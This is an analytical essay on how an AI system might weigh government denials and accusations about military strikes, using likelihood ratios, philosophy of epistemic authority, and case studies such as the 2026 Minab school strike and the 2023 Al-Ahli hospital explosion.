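Rebels who accuse the air force are an interested party too. Suppose they would blame it for 95% of the market explosions it caused and for 60% of those it didn't, including those caused by their own stray rockets. Their accusation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raises a credence of 50% to 61%. Adding the first government's denial lowers it to 56%, if neither statement affects the other. Together the two statements barely change the observer's credence, so the judgment depends almost entirely on the videos, the crater and the tail fin.

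An AI system should judge every government's denials by the same standard, including those of the country where its developer is based. Some denials can still deserve more weight than others. Where courts, journalists and opposition politicians regularly expose false statements, officials have more reason to avoid them, and the record may show that they do. But any difference in weight should come from the record and the circumstances, not from whether the country is an ally. A simple check for this bias is to swap the names of the two countries, leave the evidence and their records unchanged, and see whether the system's answer changes.

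A government's record of true and false denials can be misleading. Journalists often report that a government has lied but seldom that it told the truth, so true denials are easy to overlook. False denials that nobody exposed also look the same as true ones. The best sample is therefore a set of similar cases that strong independent evidence later settled, whether the denial proved true or false. The cases should be similar because a government can be truthful about train crashes and still lie about secret raids.

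Zlotnick also warns against counting the same doubt twice. An analyst in 1962 might have thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba, because doing so seemed foolish. That low prior should count, but only once. If the analyst also uses it to dismiss Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles as unreliable, the analyst discards good evidence. A reader who is already sure of a government's guilt can make the same mistake in the other direction, by deciding that its denial is a lie and then treating the lie as further proof of guilt.

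### Should an authority's belief replace your own reasons?

This arithmetic assumes that a reader should weigh an official's word against other evidence. Some philosophers reject that assumption for genuine authorities. Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that an authority's belief gives you a reason that replaces your other reasons for or against the claim. Philosophers call this pre-emption: you still remember your own reasons, but you stop counting them. On Zagzebski's view, you can justify this by judging conscientiously that believing the authority is more likely than working the question out yourself to give you a true belief, or one that will survive your own careful reflection.

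The main argument for pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account of political authority Zagzebski adapts. Suppose an expert makes fewer mistakes than you do. If you give the expert's opinion extra weight but sometimes overrule it, you keep your own higher error rate in those cases, so you would do better to follow the expert every time.

Jennifer Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support the point. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by guessing green on about three quarters of the turns, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

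Lackey rejects pre-emption, the view that an authority's word should replace your other reasons for belief instead of being weighed with them. A person raised in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leader is the best guide to the truth, and pre-emption would make it rational for them to believe whatever the leader teaches. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can give you reason to stop regarding someone as an authority. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, you would trust your own belief that this was too many. Lackey responds that recognizing the advice as outrageous already involves weighing it against what else you know about pills, which pre-emption rules out.

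Lackey also argues that Raz's argument proves less than it seems to. You could follow an expert every time because their word always outweighed your other reasons, without replacing them. And you could do even better by following the expert except when what they say is highly doubtful. Lackey sees an expert as an adviser, like an expert witness whose testimony jurors weigh along with everything else. Treating experts as advisers also helps when two of them contradict each other, because a reader can compare their reasons. The reader couldn't do that if each expert's word had displaced all the other evidence.

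Defenders of pre-emption have since narrowed it. Thomas Grundmann still argues, in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), that laypeople can't reject an expert's judgement just because it strikes them as outrageous. Augusto Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a version that Grundmann developed with Jan Constantin. In this version, laypeople must set aside evidence only if it comes from the expert's own field and they have no reason to think the expert ignored it. Hexsel also objects to Lackey's proposed exception for cases where a layperson is certain that the expert is wrong, because laypeople are often certain but mistaken. The same concern applies to chatbots, which can sound certain about any claim.

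But even if Zagzebski is right about pre-emption, it gives little support to a denial from a government accused of a strike. Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), concerns experts who use their authority to harm the people who trust them. One case, as Hexsel describes it, is a gynaecologist who assaulted patients, which raises the question of whether pre-emption would require a patient to believe such a doctor's claim that a procedure was standard. Hexsel replies that pre-emption applies to what an authority believes, and a liar's words don't reveal that. This answers the objection, but it also means that pre-emption gives no guidance about a denial until the listener has some reason to think it sincere.

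Anne Baril's review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* explains that relying on what an authority tells you requires trusting both their accuracy and their sincerity. Zagzebski argues that we can trust a speaker's sincerity because people naturally tell the truth unless they have a special reason not to. Officials accused of killing shoppers in a market have a strong reason not to. Guerrero reaches a similar conclusion about all experts whose interests differ from their listeners', including politicians and military officials. In such cases, listeners have no default right to believe a bare statement and need some evidence that the speaker is honest as well as informed.

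### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two people who claim expertise, and suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, qualified experts' ratings of the two, each side's interests or biases, and each side's track record. He meant these mainly for disputes over specialised knowledge, and some work better than others for judging between a government and its accusers.

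Each side's arguments are more useful here than in a scientific dispute. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can check, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can check too. Much of the evidence about a strike is exoteric, or becomes so once an investigator publishes the coordinates, so readers can often examine it themselves. Goldman also suggests watching whether one side keeps answering the other's points without getting replies to its own. If the government never explains the tail fin, that counts against it. Guerrero points out that coaching can make anyone sound well prepared, so an AI system should check whether a side has answered the evidence and ignore how confident that side sounds.

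Agreement among officials is usually weak evidence because, like copied news reports, their statements may all come from one source. Goldman makes the same point about experts who merely follow one another. A foreign ministry, an ambassador and an allied government may all repeat the air force's denial without having seen any flight logs. The ally's agreement would count if it had checked the tracks on its own radar. Expert ratings and credentials can show that a military investigator is competent, but they are little help in predicting whether the investigator's superiors will publish an embarrassing result.

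Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those with non-profit sponsors. A similar gap between a military's own inquiries and outside ones would be a reason to discount the military's favourable findings. But everyone knows that an accused government has an interest, and its accusers have one too. Guerrero notes that disclosing an interest does little good when listeners already know about it, and it can't settle a dispute in which both sides have one.

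Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best evidence a layperson can get. A layperson can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but can see on the day whether it was right. Denials can likewise be checked when satellite images or court records come out later. Guerrero would add a record of integrity, including whether the speaker has repeated claims after others refuted them, quoted selectively or refused to share data. These signs help because a government can be well informed and still have a bad record of telling people what it knows.

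*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on Goldman's problem. It's reasonable to doubt that laypeople can reliably pick the better of two physicists. But whether a bomb fell on a market is often easier to judge, because a reader with good documentary evidence may not need to decide which speaker to trust.

### The case for deferring to officials

A developer could still reasonably program an AI system to accept official accounts of developing events by default. Officials have radar, intercepted messages and reports from people at the scene, and they may have good reasons to keep this evidence secret. A chatbot that contradicts them on the basis of a few videos may be missing the decisive evidence. This is a strong reason to take officials seriously when they have no stake in the answer. For example, a chatbot that looks up an earthquake's magnitude from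 a national seismic agency should normally accept the figure.

When the officials are accused of something, however, secret information helps them know the truth but doesn't make them more willing to tell it. If a government denies every strike, its denials give listeners no information, however much it knows. An AI system can allow for unseen evidence by staying somewhat less certain, particularly about intent, where cockpit recordings or target lists might matter most. It can't assume that the unseen evidence favours the officials, because secret files may also contain proof that they are lying.

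Another argument for deference is that it makes a system harder to manipulate, because anyone can post a fake video or flood the web with copies, but few people can publish on a ministry's website. Yet deference doesn't settle which ministry to believe when two of them disagree. Much of the material that the Pravda network spreads comes from Russian officials and state media, so a system that deferred to officials would accept some of it without checking. Requiring independent reports and checking where footage was filmed would make it much harder for either a prankster or a ministry to mislead the system.

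Caution matters more for a system with millions of users than for a single commentator. If a popular chatbot wrongly blames an air force, or a retired banker, the accusation may reach a huge audience before anyone can correct it. Waiting for officials and then repeating a false denial to that audience also does harm, for instance by persuading people that the witnesses are liars.

The harm a mistake would cause should make an AI system more careful about what it asserts, but shouldn't change how likely it thinks the claim is. If wrongly accusing someone is nine times as bad as failing to name a guilty person, the system should make the accusation outright only if it is more than 90% confident. Below that, it can describe the evidence and how strongly it points to someone, or leave out a private individual's name. A government accused of a strike needs less protection than a private individual,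 because it can answer publicly and release its records.

Finally, officials are accountable in ways that chatbots and anonymous accounts aren't, and nobody elected AI companies to decide whether a government is lying. Voters can remove officials, judges can question them under oath, and legislators can demand documents. Where this accountability works, officials are less likely to issue false denials, so their denials are already stronger evidence. Deferring to them automatically as well would count the same advantage twice. Where the government controls the courts and the press, officials face little accountability, so their denials gain little weight from it.

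Deference could also weaken the accountability that is supposed to justify it. If chatbots repeat a denial until the government withdraws it, fewer people will ask a lying government awkward questions, and lying will become less risky. Suppose the first government responds by denying 95% of its strikes instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio of its denials rises to 0.97, so a denial now lowers the probability that it carried out a strike only from 50% to 49%, even when the denial is true.

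## What could be known about the Minab school strike, and when?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, while President Trump blamed Iran. By November, the Pentagon had not formally accepted responsibility.

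The fullest version of the accusation is that the United States knowingly attacked a school with a Tomahawk cruise missile and killed at least 165 people. The table shows how much credence each part deserved, given the evidence public at the time. The figures are illustrative judgements.

| Component | Version at issue | Feb 28, evening | March 5 | March 8 | March 27 | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
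| Whether it happened | An explosion wrecked the school | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Where and when | In Minab, before noon | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| By what means | A Tomahawk hit the school | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Who did it | The United States | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| With what intent | US planners knew it was a school | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
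| How many it harmed | At least 100 dead | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| How many it harmed | At least 165 dead | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

### Before anyone had seen the weapon

On the first evening, there were pictures of a ruined school and an accusation from Iran, but no footage of a missile. The United States and Israel were both bombing Iran, and one of Iran's own missiles could also have gone astray. A reasonable starting estimate is a 50% chance that the United States hit the school, about 33% that Israel did, and about 17% that an Iranian misfire did.

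The official time of the strike, 10:45, is probably half an hour too early. Al Jazeera (2026) reported on March 3 that satellite images showed the school intact at 10:23, and that Iranian sources said a missile had hit it by 10:45. The provincial governor also gave 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths from air strikes, has collected later times from people who were there. An injured teacher remembered 11:16. A mother said that the school phoned at 11:08 to send the children home, and that her husband arrived at 11:20, just as the missile struck. The discrepancy is no reason to doubt that the strike happened, but anyone who compared the official time with flight records would probably have checked the wrong period.

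The first good evidence about who struck the school came from satellites. NPR obtained images from the company Planet that suggested a precision strike on seven buildings, according to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026). A single stray missile could not have hit them all. On March 5, The New York Times' *Analysis Suggests School Was Hit Amid U.S. Strikes on Iranian Naval Base* combined new satellite images with social media posts and verified videos, and concluded that the school was apparently hit during an attack on the naval base, in a part of Iran where officials said US forces were operating.

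A likelihood ratio of 4 seems fair for all this evidence, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. It shouldn't be much higher, because the images showed what was hit but didn't identify the weapon. Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzales, told PolitiFact that it was hard to know who was responsible while there was no evidence about the weapon.

Also on March 5, Reuters cited two unnamed US officials as saying that US military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible but had not finished their work (recounted later in Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials seldom invent a finding that their own side killed schoolchildren, though an investigation less than a week old can be wrong. A ratio of 3 raises the credence to 92%.

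### "Done by Iran"

Two days later, reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about the school. "From what I've seen, that was done by Iran," he replied, according to Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026). He gave no evidence beyond saying that Iran's weapons were inaccurate. If they were, Iran is less likely to have been responsible, because the satellite images showed accurate hits on a row of Iranian buildings.

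An off-hand presidential denial is weak evidence, so a likelihood ratio of 0.95 leaves the credence at 92%. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not back up the president's denial when asked about the strike on *60 Minutes* that Sunday. He said "we're still investigating," which neither accepts nor denies responsibility, and added that the United States never targets civilians, which is a general denial of intent. An AI system that told users that week "the US says Iran did it" would have misreported the president's own remark as the government's position.

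Israeli and Iranian monarchist accounts supported the misfire theory with pictures of what they said was a failed IRGC missile. The Guardian found that the pictures came from Zanjan, a city in north-western Iran. This doesn't refute the theory, but the only support left for it is the president's word.

### What the March 8 video showed

On March 8, Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a video in which a missile falls on a building near the school. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes a three-second clip that Bellingcat shared. In it, a dark plume rises and mixes with smoke already in the air, probably from earlier strikes. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk and worked out where the camera was pointing. AP and Sky News each also located the scene.

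The building in the clip was a clinic in the complex. The clip does not show the school being hit, and the smoke suggests that it had been hit already. Many readers got a different impression. Coast FM told its audience that the video suggested a US Tomahawk "hit the school". That claim depends on several further assumptions.

How strongly the clip supports American responsibility depends on the alternative. Just before it appeared, the observer's credences were about 92% for the United States, 5% for Israel and 3% for Iran. Suppose such a clip had a 60% chance of surfacing if American missiles were hitting the base, whether one of them or a stray Iranian missile hit the school, and almost no chance if Israel alone was attacking the base. The clip then raises the United States to 97% and nearly eliminates Israel, but leaves Iran at 3%. The likelihood ratio for the United States against the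 other two combined is about 3.

The clip was poor evidence against the theory that a misfired Iranian missile hit the school, which was roughly the president's view. Bellingcat wrote at the time that the footage "would appear to contradict" him. An American missile hitting the clinic does contradict the idea that Iran alone struck the compound, but it doesn't rule out an Iranian missile hitting the school. The case against that possibility rested on the satellite images and the officials' accounts.

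### Could the clip be fake, or the missile Iranian?

Mehr's involvement calls for caution because Iran wanted the world to blame the United States. NPR thought the clip was authentic partly because details such as the sign at the clinic entrance matched the real place, and AI-generated videos of the war seldom got such details right. That argument gets weaker as video models improve. A forger could also have studied the satellite images, which became public before the clip did.

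Without the clip, the observer would still be 92% confident on March 8 about who carried out the strike, so a successful forgery would have misled people more about the strength of the evidence than about who was responsible.

Trump also claimed, without giving evidence, that Iran had Tomahawks. Bellingcat wrote on March 8 that the United States was the only participant in the war "known to have" them, which leaves a small possibility that Iran had some too. But to have carried out the strike with one, Iran would have needed a working missile, the equipment to program and launch it, and a reason to fire it at its own base. The US military had said that it was firing Tomahawks at Iran. Iran Today, an anonymous website and therefore only a lead, reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters this on March 2 and two days later displayed a map of American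 strikes that included Minab.

### The leaked finding of March 11

On March 11 the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had reportedly used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to draw up the target coordinates. The school building had once been part of the base.

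Other outlets confirmed the story the same day. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, relied on one unnamed official, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) on two. If these officials were different people, the preliminary finding almost certainly existed, but they all described one inquiry, which Reuters had reported on six days before. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published on March 12, drew its account of the finding from the Times, so it doesn't count as another source.

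Given what Reuters had already reported, a ratio of 3 is enough for the whole group, and the credence reaches 99%.

Airwars writes that on March 17 Reuters "walked back" its first story. This seems to be a misreading, because the later article repeated that investigators thought US forces were likely responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. The first story had included the same caveat.

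### Two waves

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing*, published on March 27, analysed two more videos, both released by Iran's foreign ministry. In the first, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, at least ten missiles land within 50 seconds. The fourth lands in the area of the school, but another damaged building stands about 100 metres away in the same direction, so Bellingcat could not tell which of the two the missile hit.

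The second video shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings inside the base. One of these impacts also appears in the March 8 clip, from another angle. The school is out of the frame.

Bellingcat used shadows to estimate that the first video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30, and the March 8 clip between 13:30 and 14:30. A separate video posted on Telegram shows the school already smouldering, with shadows that match the earlier period. Bellingcat concluded that there were at least two waves of strikes, an hour or more apart, and that the school was hit in the first.

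This weakened the simplest argument from the March 8 clip. The Tomahawk in the clip hit a different building, well after the school was in ruins, and nobody had published footage in which the first wave's weapons could be identified. The argument therefore assumes that whoever bombed the base in the early afternoon had also bombed it that morning. That is very likely, since two sources told CBS News that Israel's military was not operating in the area, and Iran had no reason to hit its own base ten times in a minute. But it is still an inference, and the argument depends heavily on it.

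The debris is weak evidence of what hit the school. Iranian media published photographs of missile parts that they said came from the school. Specialists at the Open Source Munitions Portal identified them as pieces of a Tomahawk, and the Times matched a number on one to a Tomahawk contract. Bellingcat agreed that the parts came from a Tomahawk but could not verify where they had been found. Tomahawks had hit the base next door, so Iranian officials had genuine debris nearby whatever had struck the school. If they would have shown such pieces 90% of the time when a Tomahawk hit the school and 60% of the time when something else did, the photographs raise the odds that it was a Tomahawk by a factor of only 1.5.

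| Premise | Evidence by March 27 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The March 8 clip is real and shows the complex in Minab | Three organisations matched the location; a second video shows the same impact | Strong |
| The missile in it is a Tomahawk | Its appearance; weapons specialists agree | Strong |
| Only the United States could have fired it | No other party to the war is known to have any | Very strong |
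| The same attacker carried out the first wave | Same base, same day; reports that Israel was not operating there | Strong, but indirect |
| The first wave hit the school | Shadows in the Telegram video; an explosion in the right area | Fairly strong |
| The missile that hit the school was a Tomahawk | Debris from an unverified spot; Tomahawks in the second wave | Moderate |

The foreign ministry had also chosen what to release. The second video contained annotations and pauses, and its frames were out of order in a couple of places. Bellingcat asked whether a longer version of the first video existed and got no answer. A full recording might have shown which building the fourth missile hit. Altogether, the March 27 evidence deserves a ratio of about 2.

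### An admiral's careful answer

The closest thing to an official admission came on May 19, when Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, appeared before the House Armed Services Committee. His staff had looked into 39 incidents described by the New York Times. "Only one of them correlated with a US strike," he said, and named Minab. He would not say that the United States was responsible.

Cooper was speaking on the record after a review, and his words hurt his own side, so they deserve far more weight than the president's. "Correlated" might mean only that American forces struck the same place on the same day, so the ratio is nearer 5 than 50. In the same sentence, he called the school "an active IRGC base". That claim excuses the strike, and satellite images count against the claim because they show a wall between the school and the base by 2016.

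### The calculation, and how far it can be trusted

The third and fourth columns below are for the observer described so far. The last two are for a sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 3 and gives less weight to each piece of evidence against the United States and more to Trump's denial. All the ratios are invented for illustration.

| Date | Evidence | Observer's ratio | Observer's credence | Sceptic's ratio | Sceptic's credence |
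|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 28 | Starting point | – | 50% | – | 25% |
| March 5 | Satellite images and location | 4 | 80% | 2 | 40% |
| March 5 | Reuters' two officials | 3 | 92% | 1.5 | 50% |
| March 7 | Trump blames Iran | 0.95 | 92% | 0.5 | 33% |
| March 8 | Tomahawk hits the clinic | 3 | 97% | 1.5 | 43% |
| March 11 | Preliminary finding leaks | 3 | 99% | 2 | 60% |
| March 27 | Two waves and debris | 2 | 99.5% | 1.2 | 64% |
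| May 19 | Cooper's testimony | 5 | 99.9% | 3 | 84% |

On March 8 these two people would have disagreed sharply, one at 97% and the other at 43%. Their estimates eventually move much closer as both take in the same evidence. If the sceptic had started from even odds and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been 94%.

Some of the sceptic's numbers are hard to defend. By giving Trump's remark a ratio of 0.5, the sceptic assumes that Trump would be half as likely to deny a strike his forces had carried out as one they hadn't. Replacing that ratio with the observer's 0.95 raises the sceptic's final probability to 91%. The sceptic's choices also all lean the same way, and small doubts compound just as small pieces of evidence do.

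The observer would have reached the same conclusion without whole categories of evidence. Ignoring every anonymous official would still have put them at 96% by March 27, and ignoring the weapon footage and debris from Iran instead would have put them at 97%.

The last figure in the observer's column is still too high. It means odds of about 1,000 to 1, and nobody can estimate seven ratios accurately enough to justify them. If each of the six ratios that count against the United States is 50% too large, the odds drop to about 90 to 1, so this kind of reasoning can't support a credence above 0.99.

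### How many people died

The reported death toll rose for days and then fell. Within hours of the strike, Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead, and the governor of Minab said that 51 students had been killed. A day later, the education ministry said that 149 students had died. Totals of 165 and 168 followed, and many news organisations settled on "at least 175".

On April 9 the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official total from 168 to 156. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Recovery workers had found many of the bodies in pieces, and DNA testing took weeks, which would explain an early overcount. The revision is more believable because it went against Iran's interest.

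Airwars checked the prosecutor's claim by looking for other sources for each name, and at one stage had found them for 152 of the 156. In October it estimated that 157 to 168 people had died and had identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children. The list includes two boys with almost identical names, so it may still count one boy twice. The death toll is very probably between 150 and 160.

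The old figures kept circulating after April. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. In July, a CNN report carried by KEYT attributed a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. The earlier 168 had been the total for children and adults together, so someone had probably mistaken it for the number of children. A search that month would have found several figures in respectable outlets, and the most common one was not the best supported.

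### The unpublished report

On March 10 a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April, according to sources in a CNN story published by Egypt Independent. In June a source told NBC News (*Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*) that CENTCOM had completed its investigation, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators demanded the report by July 20. In October the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that the Pentagon would hold the report back until after the midterm elections. On November 9, after the elections, the Pentagon still described the investigation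 as ongoing.

An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further into failures going back years. That explanation may be true, but it is also convenient. Either way, the delay hardly changes the credence in American responsibility, which was already nearly as high as it could be.

By June, President Trump's account had changed. Asked about the strike, he said, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." That isn't a formal admission, but it makes little sense if Iran fired the missile. An AI system answering in July should have dated his first statement to March 7, included his June statement, and given the Pentagon's position as "under investigation".

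Airwars still classed the event as a "likely strike" in October. It reserves the higher grade, "declared", for cases with a public official statement or a decisive one on the record. "Likely" therefore reflects what the government had said, and a system that read it as a 70% probability would badly understate the evidence.

### Was it deliberate?

People who argue about whether the strike was deliberate often mean different things by "deliberate". American planners almost certainly meant to hit that building. Whether they knew it was a school is a separate question, and so is whether they should have known.

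The officials who leaked the preliminary finding called the strike a mistake, a self-serving claim that has some support. Satellite images confirm that the building lay inside the base in 2013 and outside it by 2016, so an old target file would have led to this error. The accusation that planners knowingly chose a school has no comparable evidence. Al Jazeera raised that possibility on March 3, along with negligence, because the separation had been visible for a decade. Its visibility is good evidence that planners could have known about the separation, but much weaker evidence that they did.

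The case for recklessness grew through the summer. Reuters had found in March that the school had a website with years of photographs of its pupils. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the target's status as early as 2019. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings in its targeting software to recheck old intelligence. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building and acted recklessly about the risk that it was civilian. Credences of about 0.9 in serious negligence and 0.05 in a knowing attack on a school fit this evidence.

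Later reports also clarified how early the military had known. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July, citing an unnamed official, that the military had evidence "almost immediately" that the school site had been struck. Taken literally, that statement covers only where the strike landed, not who carried it out. Bloomberg reported on September 18 that, according to officials, Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. If so, Trump blamed Iran a week after people in his own government had learned otherwise, though he may not have been told.

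Bloomberg based its account on officials involved in the unreleased review, who described a "cascade of preventable failures". Two days later, Erfan (2026) summarised that account for a partisan newsletter in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The summary listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes. The headline mentioned only AI, and attributed to the Pentagon a conclusion that the Pentagon had never published.

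## How have official accounts of other events held up?

President Trump's first account of the Minab strike turned out to be wrong, but one case is a poor guide to how much trust official accounts deserve. In four other cases, outsiders could later check what officials had said against video, damage or records. In three of them, a government defended its own forces with claims that the evidence contradicted. In the fourth, at a hospital in Gaza, the evidence weakened the accusation, and the accused army's denial has mostly held up.

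| Event | First official account | What undermined it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Ahli hospital, October 2023 | Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike | A small crater, the sound of a rocket motor, missing debris | Four days to a detailed analysis |
| Kabul, August 2021 | The US military said it had hit a car carrying explosives | Security camera footage, interviews, damage at the site | 12 days; the military admitted the mistake after 19 |
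| Rafah, March 2025 | The Israeli military said vehicles had approached without lights | A dead medic's phone video | 12 days |
| Minneapolis, January 2026 | The US government said a man had approached officers with a handgun | Bystanders' videos | Hours |

### The accusation at Al-Ahli

On the evening of October 17, 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, something exploded in the courtyard of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. The health ministry in Gaza's Hamas-led government blamed an Israeli air strike. News organisations soon reported 500 dead, a figure that may have come from a mistranslated count of dead and injured combined.

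About two hours after the explosion, the top headline on the New York Times homepage read "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say", according to archived copies in Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023). Nearly two hours later, the editors removed the phrase "Israeli Strike" and added Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket had misfired. Half an hour after that, they also replaced "strike" with "blast". As Lawfare points out, "strike" implies an intentional attack.

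The first headline named its source, but the editors conceded six days later that their early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and hadn't made clear that nobody could yet verify them. It was reasonable that evening to think Israel was probably responsible, since it had been bombing Gaza heavily for days, and a credence of 0.8 would have been defensible. Readers still needed to know that the ministry had had very little time to find out what had exploded.

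The Israeli military first said it was checking. Later that evening it blamed a failed rocket launched by Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian armed group, and cited "intelligence from multiple sources", according to DW. Islamic Jihad denied it. An aide to the Israeli prime minister had meanwhile posted that the air force had hit a Hamas base inside the hospital, then deleted the post. The post looked like an admission against interest, but the aide may only have been reacting to the headlines.

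### A real video that people misread

The next day an Israeli military spokesman, Peter Lerner, went on CNN and the BBC with a printed frame from Al Jazeera's live broadcast. In the footage, a light climbs over Gaza and bursts, and eight seconds later there is an explosion at the hospital. Lerner said the light was the failing rocket. The Associated Press relied heavily on the same footage when it concluded on October 21 that a Palestinian rocket was probably to blame, and half a dozen experts told the agency this was the most likely explanation.

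Within hours, an open-source analyst pointed to another recording, from a livestream camera 62 kilometres away in the Israeli town of Bat Yam, which showed that the light was much farther from the hospital than it had seemed. In *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, Biesecker withdrew the earlier video as evidence and reported that the projectile had come from Israel.

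The research group Forensic Architecture combined the two camera angles to work out the missile's position frame by frame. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* puts the burst 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital, and identifies the missile as a probable Israeli interceptor. The time an object takes to fall, ignoring air resistance, is the square root of twice the height divided by the acceleration of gravity:

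√(2 × 5,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 32 seconds

Debris from the burst couldn't have reached the ground in eight seconds, let alone the hospital. The footage was genuine, and the camera's location was known. The mistake was about distance, because a single camera can't show how far away a light in a dark sky is.

### What was left without the video

AP kept its conclusion, which had some support from other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2023) used photographs to measure the crater at about 90 by 60 centimetres and no more than 40 deep, far too small for the large bombs Israel was dropping on Gaza. A video filmed 160 metres away recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, which bombs and artillery shells don't have. The fireball and burned-out cars suggested that leftover rocket propellant had ignited fuel in the car park.

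Human Rights Watch found it "highly unlikely" that a large air-dropped bomb caused the damage, which it said was consistent with the rockets that Palestinian groups commonly use. It did not decide who fired. Ruling out a large bomb is easier than ruling out every Israeli weapon, but the marks around the crater also lacked the regular pattern that some of Israel's common guided missiles leave.

Gaza's authorities probably hold better evidence. A photograph from that evening shows police bomb-disposal staff working at the crater, and a witness said interior ministry employees had taken all the shrapnel. One Hamas official promised the remnants would "soon be shown to the world". Another, Ghazi Hamad, later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", although large parts of a munition usually survive. Airwars quotes Marc Garlasco, a former UN investigator, as saying he had not seen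 a site without weapon remnants in 20 years of such work.

Showing fragments of an Israeli weapon would have been a propaganda victory for Hamas. Suppose its officials would still have failed to show them 20% of the time, and would nearly always have withheld fragments of a Palestinian rocket. Their failure to show any fragments is then about five times as likely with a Palestinian rocket as with an Israeli weapon.

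The US assessment agreed with Israel's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two shared some evidence. Dawn reported that the Americans used intercepted communications supplied by Israel, as well as images and public video. If Israel had misread those intercepts or supplied them selectively, the Americans could have reached the same wrong conclusion.

### Forensic Architecture's dissent

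Israel pointed to a salvo of 17 rockets fired from south-west of the hospital less than a minute before the explosion. Research based on Israeli military data suggests that 10 to 20% of rockets from Gaza fail. If each rocket independently had a 10% chance of failing, at least one in a salvo of 17 would fail about 83% of the time (1 − 0.9^17).

Forensic Architecture matched two videos and found that all 17 of these rockets had stopped flaring about 4 kilometres west of the hospital, after covering similar distances at similar speeds. An aerospace expert, whom it does not name, said this meant they had used up their propellant. If so, none of them had much propellant left to burn at the hospital.

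In separate Forensic Architecture research, the surgeon Ghassan Abu-Sittah, who was working at al-Ahli that night, recalls that most of the injuries he saw were wounds from munition fragments rather than burns. A nurse at al-Shifa, the hospital that received many of the wounded, told Human Rights Watch that most had second- or third-degree burns. The two may have treated different patients.

This is a good argument against one explanation of the fire, but a weaker argument for an Israeli weapon. Petrol and a cooking gas cylinder in the car park could also have fed the flames, and a rocket outside the visible salvo could have failed. Forensic Architecture itself calls the cause "inconclusive", although the title of its analysis accuses Israel of disinformation.

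With invented ratios, an observer who began the evening 80% sure of an Israeli strike might have updated like this:

| Evidence | Ratio in favour of a Palestinian rocket | Credence in a Palestinian rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 20% |
| Crater, motor sound and fire damage | 10 | 71% |
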